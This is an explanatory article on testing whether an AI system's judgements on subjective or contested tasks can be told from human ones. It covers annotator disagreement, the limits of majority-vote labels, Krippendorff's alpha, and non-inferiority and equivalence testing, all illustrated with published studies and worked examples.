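# Evaluating AI systems on tasks with no single correct answer: how to test whether a system's judgements can be told from human ones

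## Tasks in which human perception is what the system must predict

Five people look at two photographs and say which object looks harder. Three pick the first and two pick the second. An AI system shown the same pair picks the second. Evaluators ordinarily measure a system's accuracy as the share of its answers that match a key of correct ones, but this task has no key. The system gave the same answer as two of the five people, and the split is no evidence that those two were careless.

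Competent people disagree on many of the tasks given to AI systems, such as judging whether a remark is offensive, rating the beauty of a picture, or tracing the edge of a tumour on a scan. Researchers in computer vision, language processing, medical imaging and statistics have therefore worked on another way to evaluate a system, by testing whether its judgements can be told from human ones. Below, the *system* is the AI model under evaluation, an *annotator* is a person who gives a judgement (medical papers often say "reader" or "rater"), and an *item* is the thing judged, such as one pair of photographs. The *pool* is the whole population of annotators the evaluation refers to, and the *panel* is the few who took part.

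### Two kinds of task

Liu and Okatani (2019), in *Evaluating Artificial Systems for Pairwise Ranking Tasks Sensitive to Individual Differences*, divide recognition tasks by what the system has to predict. In some tasks, such as identifying the animal or person in a photograph, the answer exists independently of human perception. In others, the system must predict the perception itself. Their examples are how aesthetically pleasing an image is and how memorable it is. Glossiness and offensiveness belong in the same group. They point out that the claim that image-recognition networks had come to rival humans held only for tasks with independent answers, where performance is easy to define. It was unclear how to measure performance on the other tasks.

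Two questions about the same subject can differ in whether human perception is what the system must predict. A laboratory can measure hardness by pressing a point into the material, so "Which object is harder?" has an answer that no annotator can change, whereas the answer to "Which object looks harder?" depends entirely on what annotators see. The same distinction applies to The Dress, a photograph of a garment that some viewers saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) use it in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* to show that people can disagree strongly even where a measurable fact exists. An evaluator can mark viewers' answers right or wrong if the question is the colour of the fabric, but not if the system must predict what viewers see.

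Ying and colleagues draw a similar distinction between tasks with a normative standard of correctness, such as proving theorems or predicting protein structures, and tasks without one, such as judging humour or moral permissibility. Reproducing human error patterns would make a system worse at proving theorems. A fixed label is the wrong standard for a system's judgements of humour.

Some medical tasks are mixed cases, in which a fact exists but the evaluator has only experts' differing readings of it. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011) describes a database of 1,018 chest CT scans on which four experienced thoracic radiologists marked lesions. Each radiologist first worked alone, then reconsidered after seeing the other three's anonymised marks, with no obligation to agree. After this second look, at least one radiologist had marked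 each of 2,669 lesions as a nodule of 3 mm or more, but all four had done so for only 928 of them (34.7%).

Whether a nodule is malignant is a matter of fact, but the evidence that would settle it is mostly missing. *3D multi-view convolutional neural networks for lung nodule classification* reports that 157 patients in that database have diagnostic data. Chest X-rays present the same difficulty. According to *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, readers' interpretations are often the only workable reference, and readers agree poorly with one another.

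Even a diagnosis from a tissue sample may be another expert reading rather than an established fact. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals in which specialists examined tissue under the microscope, the supposed gold standard in dermatology. Their agreement was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A system that matches a panel of radiologists has predicted what radiologists see, and it may share any mistakes they make about the disease.

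### Why annotators disagree

A split of three to two can come about in quite different ways, and the count looks the same each time.

Annotators may disagree even when each is sure of their answer and would give it again tomorrow, because they perceive the item differently or bring different values to it. The Dress is an example of differing perception. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports evidence that people's moral values influence their judgements of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background does. Xu and Jurgens also warn against reading too much into group membership, because demographic attributes do not consistently explain people's answers on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are.

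Annotators may also be unsure because the item is ambiguous. Liu and Okatani imagine a plastic cup and a glass mug that look about equally glossy. A person made to choose between them is partly guessing, and might choose the other one next time. Sentences can also be ambiguous. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. In other cases, the annotator lacks context. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a remark containing a reclaimed slur. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the annotator may have no way of knowing.

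Ambiguity in an item differs from a gap in the instructions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* notes that annotators labelling the name in "Berlin decided ..." may call it a place or an organisation, unless the guidelines cover city names that stand for governments. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reserves the word "ambiguity" for instructions that leave the answer undetermined, and recommends rewriting them. That seems right, because disagreement that one more line of guidance would remove is a poor thing to ask a system to predict.

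Finally, an annotator may have made a mistake. In an example also from Chew and colleagues, an annotator who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth may mark the claim true in one session and false in the next, through tiredness or distraction. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, found such mistakes in natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. According to the first sentence in one pair, the Jesuits in Asia had made little effort to convert the local inhabitants; according to the second, their presence had helped to convert them. One of four annotators labelled the second sentence true, then rejected that label when shown it again at least a month later.

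The share of disagreement that is due to error varies with the task and with how carefully it is done. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences about chatbot replies. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. The rest is *legitimate disagreement*, which comes from differences in perception, interpretation or values, or from real ambiguity in the item. An evaluator wants the system to reflect legitimate disagreement, but not errors such as misclicks.

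Uncertainty and error are harder to tell apart than to define. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. But a person who changes an answer may have made a mistake one time or been unsure both times. Asking the same question twice therefore identifies the people who are sure but doesn't separate uncertainty from error, so evaluators also collect confidence ratings or reasons. These also help interpret ratings on a scale, where a mark near the middle could mean "moderately" or "I have no idea". For this reason, Ying and colleagues had participants place each answer on a slider from 0 to 100 and report their confidence on a separate one.

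Chew and colleagues put the matter into a formula borrowed from survey research and psychometrics:

observed label = true label + item difficulty + annotator's tendency + situational noise

The annotator's tendency is whatever that person carries from item to item, such as expertise or a bias towards one answer, while situational noise changes from one session to the next. The model treats everything except the true label as error, which makes sense if each item has one true label. That assumption is doubtful for hate speech or sentiment, so an extended version of the model lets the true label differ from annotator to annotator. A stable difference between two annotators may then not be an error by either of them. The evaluator cannot choose between the two versions from the arithmetic alone and has to consider what the task is supposed to measure.

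### The statistics that the tests rely on

The *response distribution* of an item is the share of the pool that would give each possible answer. For the two photographs, it is a single number, the share who would pick the first object. From the panel's three-to-two split, we can estimate this share as 0.6. Researchers call such an estimate a *soft label*. With only five people, the estimate is crude. If 80% of the pool favoured the first object, a panel of five would still split three to two in its favour about one time in five.

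To summarise how far annotators agree over a whole set of items, an evaluator could count matching answers, but some matches would occur by luck. An *agreement coefficient* corrects for this. The one that recurs most in this field is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

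His smallest example has two observers, Meg and Owen, who each answer 0 or 1 on ten items. Sorted by the pair of answers they received, the items fall out like this:

| | Owen answers 0 | Owen answers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg answers 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
| Meg answers 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

Meg and Owen differ on 3 + 1 = 4 of the ten items, so the observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.400. To find the disagreement expected by chance, we pool all twenty answers, which gives fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two answers drawn at random from the pool differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442 = 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on six items but do barely better than chance, because when most answers are 0, much of the agreement on 0 is expected by chance.

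An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* that a negative value points to systematic disagreement. Where the answers are points on a scale, alpha can weight each mismatch by the square of its size, so that a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. In a larger example of Krippendorff's, with four observers and twelve items, alpha is 0.743 if the five possible answers are treated as unordered categories and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

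A low alpha does not show why people disagreed. Weber-Genzel and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.35 on 500 items drawn from a set already known to divide annotators. After they dropped the labels that annotators did not stand by on review, alpha rose to 0.50, still well below 1.

Twelve items is a very small sample, and a different twelve might have given a different alpha. The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary between samples. A computer draws twelve items at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates alpha on the new set and repeats this, say, a thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results serves as a 95% confidence interval. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, did this with Krippendorff's larger example, treating the answers as unordered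 categories, and got an interval from 0.46 to 1.00, which is compatible with anything from moderate to perfect agreement. One item, on which the four observers gave four different answers, lowered alpha considerably. Without it, alpha would have been 0.86.

The choice of bootstrap procedure also matters. In simulations, Hughes found that nominal 95% intervals from a different procedure, which Krippendorff had recommended, contained the true value only 74% of the time. Resampling items shows how the result depends on the choice of items, but not how it would have changed with other annotators.

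The remaining tool, the significance test, starts from a *null hypothesis*, often the assumption that there is no difference or no effect. The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model hold. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the pool is evenly divided over the two photographs. A panel of five would then be unanimous, one way or the other, with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. This is above the customary threshold of 0.05, so even five identical answers would not be enough to reject an even division. For the split of three to two, the p-value is 1, because five people cannot split more evenly.

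This does not show that the pool is evenly divided. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's position on the subject, warn that a relatively large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, since many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. An evaluator who takes "the system does not differ from humans" as the null hypothesis, and fails to reject it, may have shown only that the panel was small. If failing to reject that hypothesis counted as a pass, the easiest way to pass a system would be to collect very little data. Non-inferiority and equivalence tests guard against this by taking a sizeable difference from humans as the null hypothesis, so that a system passes only if the data are strong enough to reject it.

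## What a majority-vote label leaves out

When a task has no answer key, evaluators who need one usually make it by vote. Several annotators judge each item, and the evaluator treats the answer most of them give, the *majority label*, as correct. The key records the same label whether five annotators split three to two or all agree.

### The label depends on who was on the panel

Suppose that 60% of the pool would say the first of two photographs shows the harder-looking object, and 40% would say the second. The evaluator draws five people at random. The second object wins the vote if three, four or all five of them happen to come from the 40%:

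10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

(There are ten ways to pick which three of the five prefer the second object, and five ways to pick which four.) So on about 32% of such items, the key would contain the answer that most of the pool rejects, even if every annotator took care. Larger panels help, but slowly where opinion is close to even:

| Division of the pool | Wrong majority, panel of 5 | Panel of 11 | Panel of 101 |
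|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 41% | 37% | 16% |
| 60 to 40 | 32% | 25% | 2% |
| 80 to 20 | 6% | 1% | almost never |

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, checked labels of this kind on real data. They took sentence pairs from two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which the original five annotators had split three to two, and had 100 new people label each pair to create ChaosNLI. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the 1,514 SNLI pairs and 32% of the 1,599 MNLI pairs. These rates apply only to the contested pairs, and the changed labels make up 4% and 5% of the full evaluation sets.

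In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the annotator must say whether she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said that she definitely was. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 said that the first sentence does not settle it. If the pool divides 93 to 7, most members of a five-person panel would disagree with the 93% view about three times in a thousand. A dataset of 10,000 items can contain a few such cases by chance, but the two groups may also have differed, since Nie and colleagues screened their annotators with test questions.

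The majority label can change when different people vote, even with 100 people on the panel. A second panel of 100 different people judged 200 items from each dataset, and its majority labels matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items.

Some datasets have only one annotation per item. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) studies a task in which annotators decide whether a picture makes a sentence true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). On 225 items, the original single label matched a new five-person majority for 83% of the items first labelled contradiction, 69% of those labelled entailment and 71% of those labelled neutral. Some of the mismatches will be due to the new majorities, which are themselves based on only five people each.

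*STABLEVAL* (2026) gives a short argument that these errors can change the ranking of systems, even over many items. If one item's majority label depends on a single vote, removing annotators at random can flip it, and the change in scores can reorder systems that were nearly tied. The argument shows that reordering is possible, but not how often it happens. Systems with very different scores will normally keep their order, so a steady ranking is weak evidence that the labels are reliable. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement between annotator pools on individual items in datasets where the rankings of six models barely changed, and attributes the steady rankings largely to the gaps between the models' scores.

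### What people score against the label

Individual people do not score 100% against a majority label. In the earlier example of a pool split 60 to 40, a key made by a panel of five has a 0.683 probability of giving the more common answer. A person from outside the panel matches that key with probability 0.6 × 0.683 + 0.4 × 0.317, or about 54%. A system that always gave the more common answer would match the key 68% of the time, so it would outscore the typical person without resembling one.

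The human figure has to come from people whose votes were not used to make the key. In the same example, panel members match the panel's majority about 70% of the time on average, simply because their own votes count towards it.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ALTRA-TEST* that an evaluator cannot tell whether a system's score is good or poor without knowing how well people do on the task. A system that scores 75% may be far behind people on one task and ahead of most of them on another.

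Ying and colleagues measured how often people chose the official answer on nine benchmarks of social and commonsense judgement, each with one official answer per item. They sampled 30 items from each benchmark, and 117 people completed 2,685 trials. Participants answered on sliders, so the researchers converted the ratings into choices. Where each option had its own slider, they took the highest-rated option. Where one slider ran between two answers, they took the answer nearer the mark. People matched the official answer 69.7% of the time, averaged over the nine benchmarks. The rate was 88% for simple ethical questions, 73% for detecting irony and 45% for judging whether a remark was supportive.

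That shortfall of 30 points has several causes. Some participants gave ratings barely to one side of the midpoint, and the conversion counted these the same as firm ratings. Some items divide people. And some official labels contradict what most people think, which can happen because benchmark labels do not always come from a vote. The official label for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but participants rated the statement 69.4 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

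Without the human figure, an evaluator can also misread a comparison. RoBERTa-large, one of the stronger language models of 2019, matched the old five-person labels on 67% of the contested MNLI items in ChaosNLI. The majority answers of the second panel of 100 people matched them on 66% of the items sampled, so the model appeared to be as good as the panel. When Nie and colleagues replaced the old labels with those of the first 100 annotators, the model fell to 64% and the second panel rose to 86%. The old labels were too unreliable to show how much better the panel was.

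Partial credit can lessen the problem. In visual question answering, a system answers an open question about a picture, and the usual scoring rule compares its answer with those of ten people. An answer earns 100% if at least four of them gave it, 90% if three did, 60% if two did and 30% if one did. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, found that all ten people gave the same answer on only 33% to 43% of questions in three such datasets, and on 3% in a fourth, VizWiz. They object that the rule can give full marks to an answer that four people gave even when the other six agreed on a different one.

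Different answers may mean much the same thing. When asked how some vegetables were being cut, four people wrote "diced", two wrote "cubed" and two wrote "squares". "Cubed" would count as wrong under an answer key that lists only the most common answer, even though most of the panel seem to have seen the same thing.

### How a system can appear to beat people

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, compared language models with people on several datasets, among them MNLI, where each item has five human labels. They drew 20 answers per item from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and took the commonest as the system's answer. They then computed Krippendorff's alpha twice, once among the five people and once between the human majority and the system:

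| Items, by how the five people answered | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between human majority and system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Judging by the first row, the system agrees with the majority slightly more than people agree with one another. The other rows show that this advantage comes from the items that divided people, where human agreement was so low that the system easily exceeded it. On the items where all five people agreed, the system gave a different answer 11% of the time, and on such items in SNLI it did so 20% of the time.

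The first column of alphas also measures agreement between individuals, each with their own habits and mistakes, while the second measures agreement between majorities, after voting has removed most of that variation. The second will therefore tend to be higher even if the system is no better than a person.

The same illusion appears even when a labeller answers at random. Elangovan and colleagues simulated two human labels per item and added a random labeller. With two possible answers, the random labeller matches the key on half the items, whoever made the key. If the two human labels differ on more than half the items, the random labeller matches the key more often than the human labels match each other.

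The researchers' remedy is to report results separately for items with high and low human agreement. This is worth doing, but the figures at the extremes need careful interpretation. The alpha among people is 1.00 on unanimous items because the researchers selected those items for unanimity. A sixth person would not have matched the other five every time. If 95% of the pool favours an answer, five people will all give it 77% of the time, but one person in twenty will still disagree. So part of the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 would remain if a careful human took the system's place. To measure that part, the evaluator would have to score another person against the same five.

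Nie and colleagues saw a related pattern in language models from 2019 and 2020. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least, where the models did little better than chance. Most of the errors the leading models shared were on low-agreement items. The researchers question whether improving scores on those items is worthwhile. The instability calculation supports their doubt, since a system that gains a few points there may only be getting better at predicting how one small panel happened to vote.

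### Separating opinion from error

Majority voting makes most sense if annotators would all give the same answer when none of them made mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested that assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

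If disagreement is only noise around one answer, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve, wider for harder pairs. If people fall into camps, the ratings should have two or more peaks, and a new group of people should produce the same peaks. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings.

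For most pairs, a single bell curve and a mixture did equally well. Where they differed, the mixture nearly always did better, so the extra peaks were a repeatable feature of how people answered. But a mixture can also do better because ratings bunched at one end of a slider don't form a bell curve, even when everybody agrees. The result is therefore good evidence that much disagreement is reproducible, but weaker evidence that people split into distinct camps on each of these items.

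Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to remove the errors and keep the opinions. They define a person's *primary label* as the answer that person would give most often if they could judge the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. Let f be the probability that any one answer differs from the primary label. On a yes-or-no question, people contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is off, so the rate of self-contradiction is

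r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a dataset of online comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had collected for training toxicity detectors. Some annotators had judged the same comment twice. In the group of comments that includes those with a 60-to-40 vote for "toxic", these annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is 0.176. If s is the true share of people whose primary label is "toxic", the share who say "toxic" on a given day is s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f. Setting that to 0.6 and solving for s gives about 0.65. The correction therefore changes a 60-to-40 split to about 65 to 35, and most of the disagreement remains.

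They then scored an ideal system, one that always gives the majority label, against the estimated primary labels of individuals. It would get a perfect score by the usual method. Its accuracy against individuals was 99.7% at telling which sense of a word a sentence uses and 91.1% at naming the object in a small photograph, but only 79.5% at rating web pages for adult content and 62.6% at rating articles for credibility.

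For toxicity, the measure was instead the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). The ideal system reached 0.73 against individuals' labels. An actual toxicity model scored 0.97 against majority labels and also 0.73 against individuals' labels. By this measure, the model was already about as good as any predictor of majority labels could be, and further training on those labels would hardly have reduced the number of people who disagreed with it.

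These ceilings are estimates, and some are rough. The credibility figure comes from only 50 articles, and no annotator rated the same article twice. The researchers therefore had to infer f from how well everyone's rating patterns predicted each annotator's answers. Without any correction, the figure would have been 49.1%. They also tested the method on 577 comments that some annotators had judged three or more times, taking each person's most common answer as their primary label. The correction brought accuracy only 27% closer to the value calculated from those answers. Such errors are too small to explain the contrast between word senses and credibility, but the exact ceilings for toxicity and credibility are uncertain.

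### When one label is enough

Many uses of human judgements require a single answer. Omar and colleagues argue that training or scoring a model usually takes one target per item, and that the signal annotators share then matters rather than the variation between them. Gordon and colleagues criticise majority labels but accept that many systems have to make one decision. A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, even if its operators know exactly how opinion is divided. If all mistakes are equally serious, choosing the majority's answer leaves the fewest people in disagreement.

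Voting is also very good at removing careless errors. Suppose that all annotators would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question if they paid attention, but each slips on 10% of items. The majority label from five annotators is then wrong on fewer than 1% of items. This depends on the annotators slipping independently. If misleading instructions push most of them towards the same wrong answer, the majority label will be wrong.

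Majority voting removes minority opinions as well as misclicks, and if the same group is usually outvoted, its view disappears from the answer key. Nie and colleagues needed to keep minority answers, so they screened the annotators instead of relying on voting to clean their data.

A majority label is adequate when nearly everyone in the pool would give the same answer and most of the remaining disagreement is error. Word senses are a good example. It is also adequate for choosing between two systems when people overwhelmingly prefer one, and Elangovan and colleagues accept even a single label per item in that case. If the system must make one decision about contested items, the majority label is a sensible target, provided the evaluator also reports the scores that people and an ideal system would achieve. It is the wrong standard for claiming that a system judges as people do, because a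 system can match every majority label and still never give the answer that 40% of people would.

An evaluator can find out early which case applies. Gordon and colleagues note that a pilot of about 1,000 items, too few to train a good classifier, is enough to estimate the ceiling, as long as several people judge each item. The individual answers must be kept, because nobody can recover them from the majority label. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* reports that researchers have called for datasets to include the raw annotations. Many datasets still do not. *Whose Gold?* examined four datasets and could not use two of them to compare annotator pools, because their creators had not recorded who gave which label.

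## Decide what the system has to show

How to test a system depends on what the evaluator wants to claim about it. Four claims are easy to confuse:

1. The system matches the consensus, giving the answer that most of the pool would give.
2. It serves as well as one more annotator.
3. Nobody could tell its answers from a person's.
4. It reproduces the spread of answers across people.

### Four respondents on one task

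A made-up task shows how much these claims can differ. Each item has two possible answers, and people in the pool split 60 to 40 between them. Most people prefer the first answer on half the items and the second on the other half, so nobody does well by always choosing the same one. The people in the minority change from item to item, so each person gives the more common answer about 60% of the time.

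Four systems attempt the task. The first uses *modal answering*, which means it always gives the answer most people would give. The second, a *sampler*, matches the human proportions by picking the more common answer with probability 0.6. The third flips a coin, and the fourth, a *contrarian*, always gives the minority answer.

| Respondent | Accuracy against the pool's majority | Agreement with a random person | Split of answers to one item, asked many times |
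|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answering | 1.00 | 0.60 | 100 to 0 |
| Sampler | 0.60 | 0.52 | 60 to 40 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 to 50 |
| Contrarian | 0 | 0.40 | 0 to 100 |
| A person from the pool | 0.60 | 0.52 | 60 to 40 across the pool |

Modal answering agrees with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose a respondent gives the more common answer on a share q of the items. It then agrees with a random person with probability

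0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

For a person, q is 0.6 and the result is 0.52. The score always rises with q, so the best possible score is 0.60, which a respondent reaches only by never giving a minority answer. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. If a system is scored on its agreement with the members of a panel, it does best by predicting the panel's majority vote on every item, or the panel's average when answers are on a numerical scale.

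But nobody in this pool always gives the more common answer. Over 100 items, a person gives it about 60 times, and rarely fewer than 50 or more than 70. The probability of giving it all 100 times is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²². This holds only if different people are in the minority on different items. If the same 60% of people sided with the majority every time, a system that always gave the more common answer would match each of them exactly, although two random people would still agree 52% of the time.

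The coin flip ignores the items, yet it scores only 0.02 below a person, because in a pool split 60 to 40 people themselves agree barely more than chance would produce (Krippendorff's alpha is 0.04). For a p to 1 − p split, the gap between a person and a coin flip is 2(p − 0.5)², which shrinks quickly as opinion approaches 50 to 50. At 80 to 20 the gap would be 0.18.

### Which system meets which claim

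The first claim, matching the consensus, suits a system that has to make one decision per item. A system that always gives the most common answer meets it perfectly. The sampler and a typical person would both make the less popular decision on 40% of items.

An evaluator who would otherwise hire another person to label thousands of items needs evidence for the second claim, that the system serves as well as one more annotator. The system must agree with the rest of the panel about as well as a person does, or better. Modal answering and the sampler both meet this standard. The coin flip falls short by 0.02 and the contrarian by 0.12.

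Omar and colleagues tested a claim of this kind on 201 pairings of a language model and a dataset. The model passed in 71 of them. In 49 of those 71, replacing one person's answer on each item with the model's increased agreement within the panel. A model can raise agreement by making fewer slips than people do or by leaving out minority opinions, and the agreement figure alone does not show which happened.

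The difference matters if the system will stand in for a study participant, because the evaluator then wants answers that nobody could tell from a person's. Modal answering fails this test because it agrees with people too much. Omar and colleagues accept this reasoning for studies of annotators' perspectives, since a system that makes answers more consistent hides the variation among people. Of the four respondents, only the sampler gives answers that can't be told from a person's.

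If the evaluator wants to predict how a population will divide, for example what share of users would find a remark offensive, the system has to reproduce the spread of answers. One answer per item cannot show that spread, so the system must answer each item many times or state a probability for each answer. The sampler matches the pool exactly, the coin flip is off by 10 percentage points, and modal answering is off by 40. On this measure, random guessing comes closer to the pool than modal answering does, even though modal answering has perfect accuracy.

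The sampler meets both of the last two claims, but a system can meet either one alone. One system could draw a single set of answers in the human proportions, store it, and repeat it whenever asked. Any one run would look like a person's answers, but the split on each item would be 100 to 0 across runs. Another system could side with the majority on every item in 60% of its runs and with the minority on every item in the rest. It would reproduce the 60-to-40 split on each item, but no single run would look like a person's answers.

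### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A non-significant difference may only mean that the evaluator collected too little data. In the made-up task, an evaluator who treated such a result as equivalence would pass almost any system.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 items. For each item, one person gives a reference answer and a second person gives a comparison answer, and the evaluator counts how often the system and the second person match the reference. The difference between the two match rates has a standard error of about 0.07, far larger than the 0.02 gap between the expected match rates of a person and a coin flip. An ordinary test at the 5% level would find no significant difference between the coin flip and a person about 94% of the time. It would miss even the contrarian, which disagrees with most of the pool on every item, about 65% of the time.

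Researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after a test found no significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

With a very large sample, even an effect far too small to matter can be statistically distinguishable from chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, uses more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough to detect such an effect.

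An evaluator can avoid both problems by choosing a *margin*, the largest difference from humans that they are willing to ignore, and comparing it with a confidence interval. *Through the looking glass* explains why some margin is unavoidable: only an infinite sample could show that two things are exactly equal. Take the system's agreement rate minus a person's, and a margin of 0.01. The system is

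- *superior* if the whole interval lies above 0,
- *non-inferior* if the whole interval lies above −0.01,
- *equivalent* if the whole interval lies between −0.01 and 0.01.

Suppose that, in a very large evaluation, the interval for modal answering's score minus a person's is 0.075 to 0.085. Modal answering is then superior and non-inferior, but not equivalent. The sampler's interval is −0.005 to 0.005, so it is non-inferior and equivalent, but not superior. The coin flip's interval is −0.025 to −0.015, so it fails all three tests. The US Food and Drug Administration draws the same distinction for medicines in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016): a new drug that is more effective than the established one is non-inferior to it, "but it would not be equivalent".

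The usual procedure for testing equivalence is *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. The null hypothesis of one test is that the system falls below people by the margin or more, and that of the other is that it exceeds them by the margin or more. The system passes only if the evaluator rejects both, so the larger p-value must be below the significance level. Running two tests does not double the risk of a false pass, because the true difference cannot lie beyond both limits at once. With each test at the 5% level, the procedure gives the same result as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference fits inside the margin. Some authorities ask for a 95% interval, which is stricter.

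A system can fail even when the observed difference is near zero. A study by He and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, could take a person's place on two tasks. On film ratings, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed, with the larger p-value at 0.004. On the truthfulness of political statements, alpha was 0.098 among people and 0.100 with the model, a difference well inside the margin of 0.034. The model still failed, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.155, because the estimates varied too much from sample to sample to rule out a difference larger than the margin.

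A real difference can also be small enough to ignore. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares listeners' ratings of two AI systems on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.229. It excludes zero, so the systems probably differ, but it falls within the margin, so they count as equivalent. The result is narrow, since a 95% interval would reach about 0.25.

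Each of the four claims can now have its own null hypothesis:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the consensus | Accuracy against the pool's majority is no higher than a required level | Superiority to that level |
| Serves as well as one more annotator | The system agrees with people less than a person does, by the margin or more | Non-inferiority |
| Nobody could tell its answers from a person's | The system's agreement with people differs from a person's by the margin or more, in either direction | Equivalence |
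| Reproduces the spread | The system's response distribution is at least the margin away from the pool's | Equivalence, with an upper limit only, since a distance cannot be negative |

For the third claim, an evaluator could compare more than agreement. If 60% of the items were indoor scenes, a system that followed the majority on all of those and opposed it on every outdoor scene would agree with people 52% of the time, exactly as a person does. Liu and Okatani examine the whole sequence of answers instead, but their null hypothesis is that the sequence came from a person. A system passes unless its answers are improbable enough under that hypothesis, so a pass means only that the hypothesis was not rejected, which is weak evidence when there are few items.

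### Choosing the margin

Drug regulators have thought carefully about how large a margin may be. Trials that compare a new drug with an established one often have no placebo group, because withholding treatment would be unethical. The FDA therefore requires the margin to be no larger than the established drug's whole effect over placebo, since a larger margin could let a drug that did nothing pass.

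In the made-up task, the coin flip is the placebo, and a person scores only 0.02 higher. With a margin of 0.10 and 1,000 items, the coin flip would pass a non-inferiority test about 97% of the time, and more items would make a pass even more likely. With enough items, modal answering would also pass a test of equivalence to a person, because its score differs from a person's by 0.08, which is within the margin.

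Regulators usually require more than proof that a drug has some effect. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, lowered the death rate after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA took the cautious figure of 2.1 as the whole effect and required a newer drug, reteplase, to preserve at least half of it, so the margin was 1.05 points.

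Halving a person's advantage over a coin flip in the same way gives a margin of 0.01. With one reference answer per item, the sampler would need about 30,000 items for an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, and about 40% more for an equivalence test. If the evaluator already knew which answer most of the pool preferred on every item, and that people give that answer 60% of the time, they could test accuracy against the majority answer instead. That would take only about 600 items, because a person's advantage over a coin flip is then 0.10 and the margin is 0.05.

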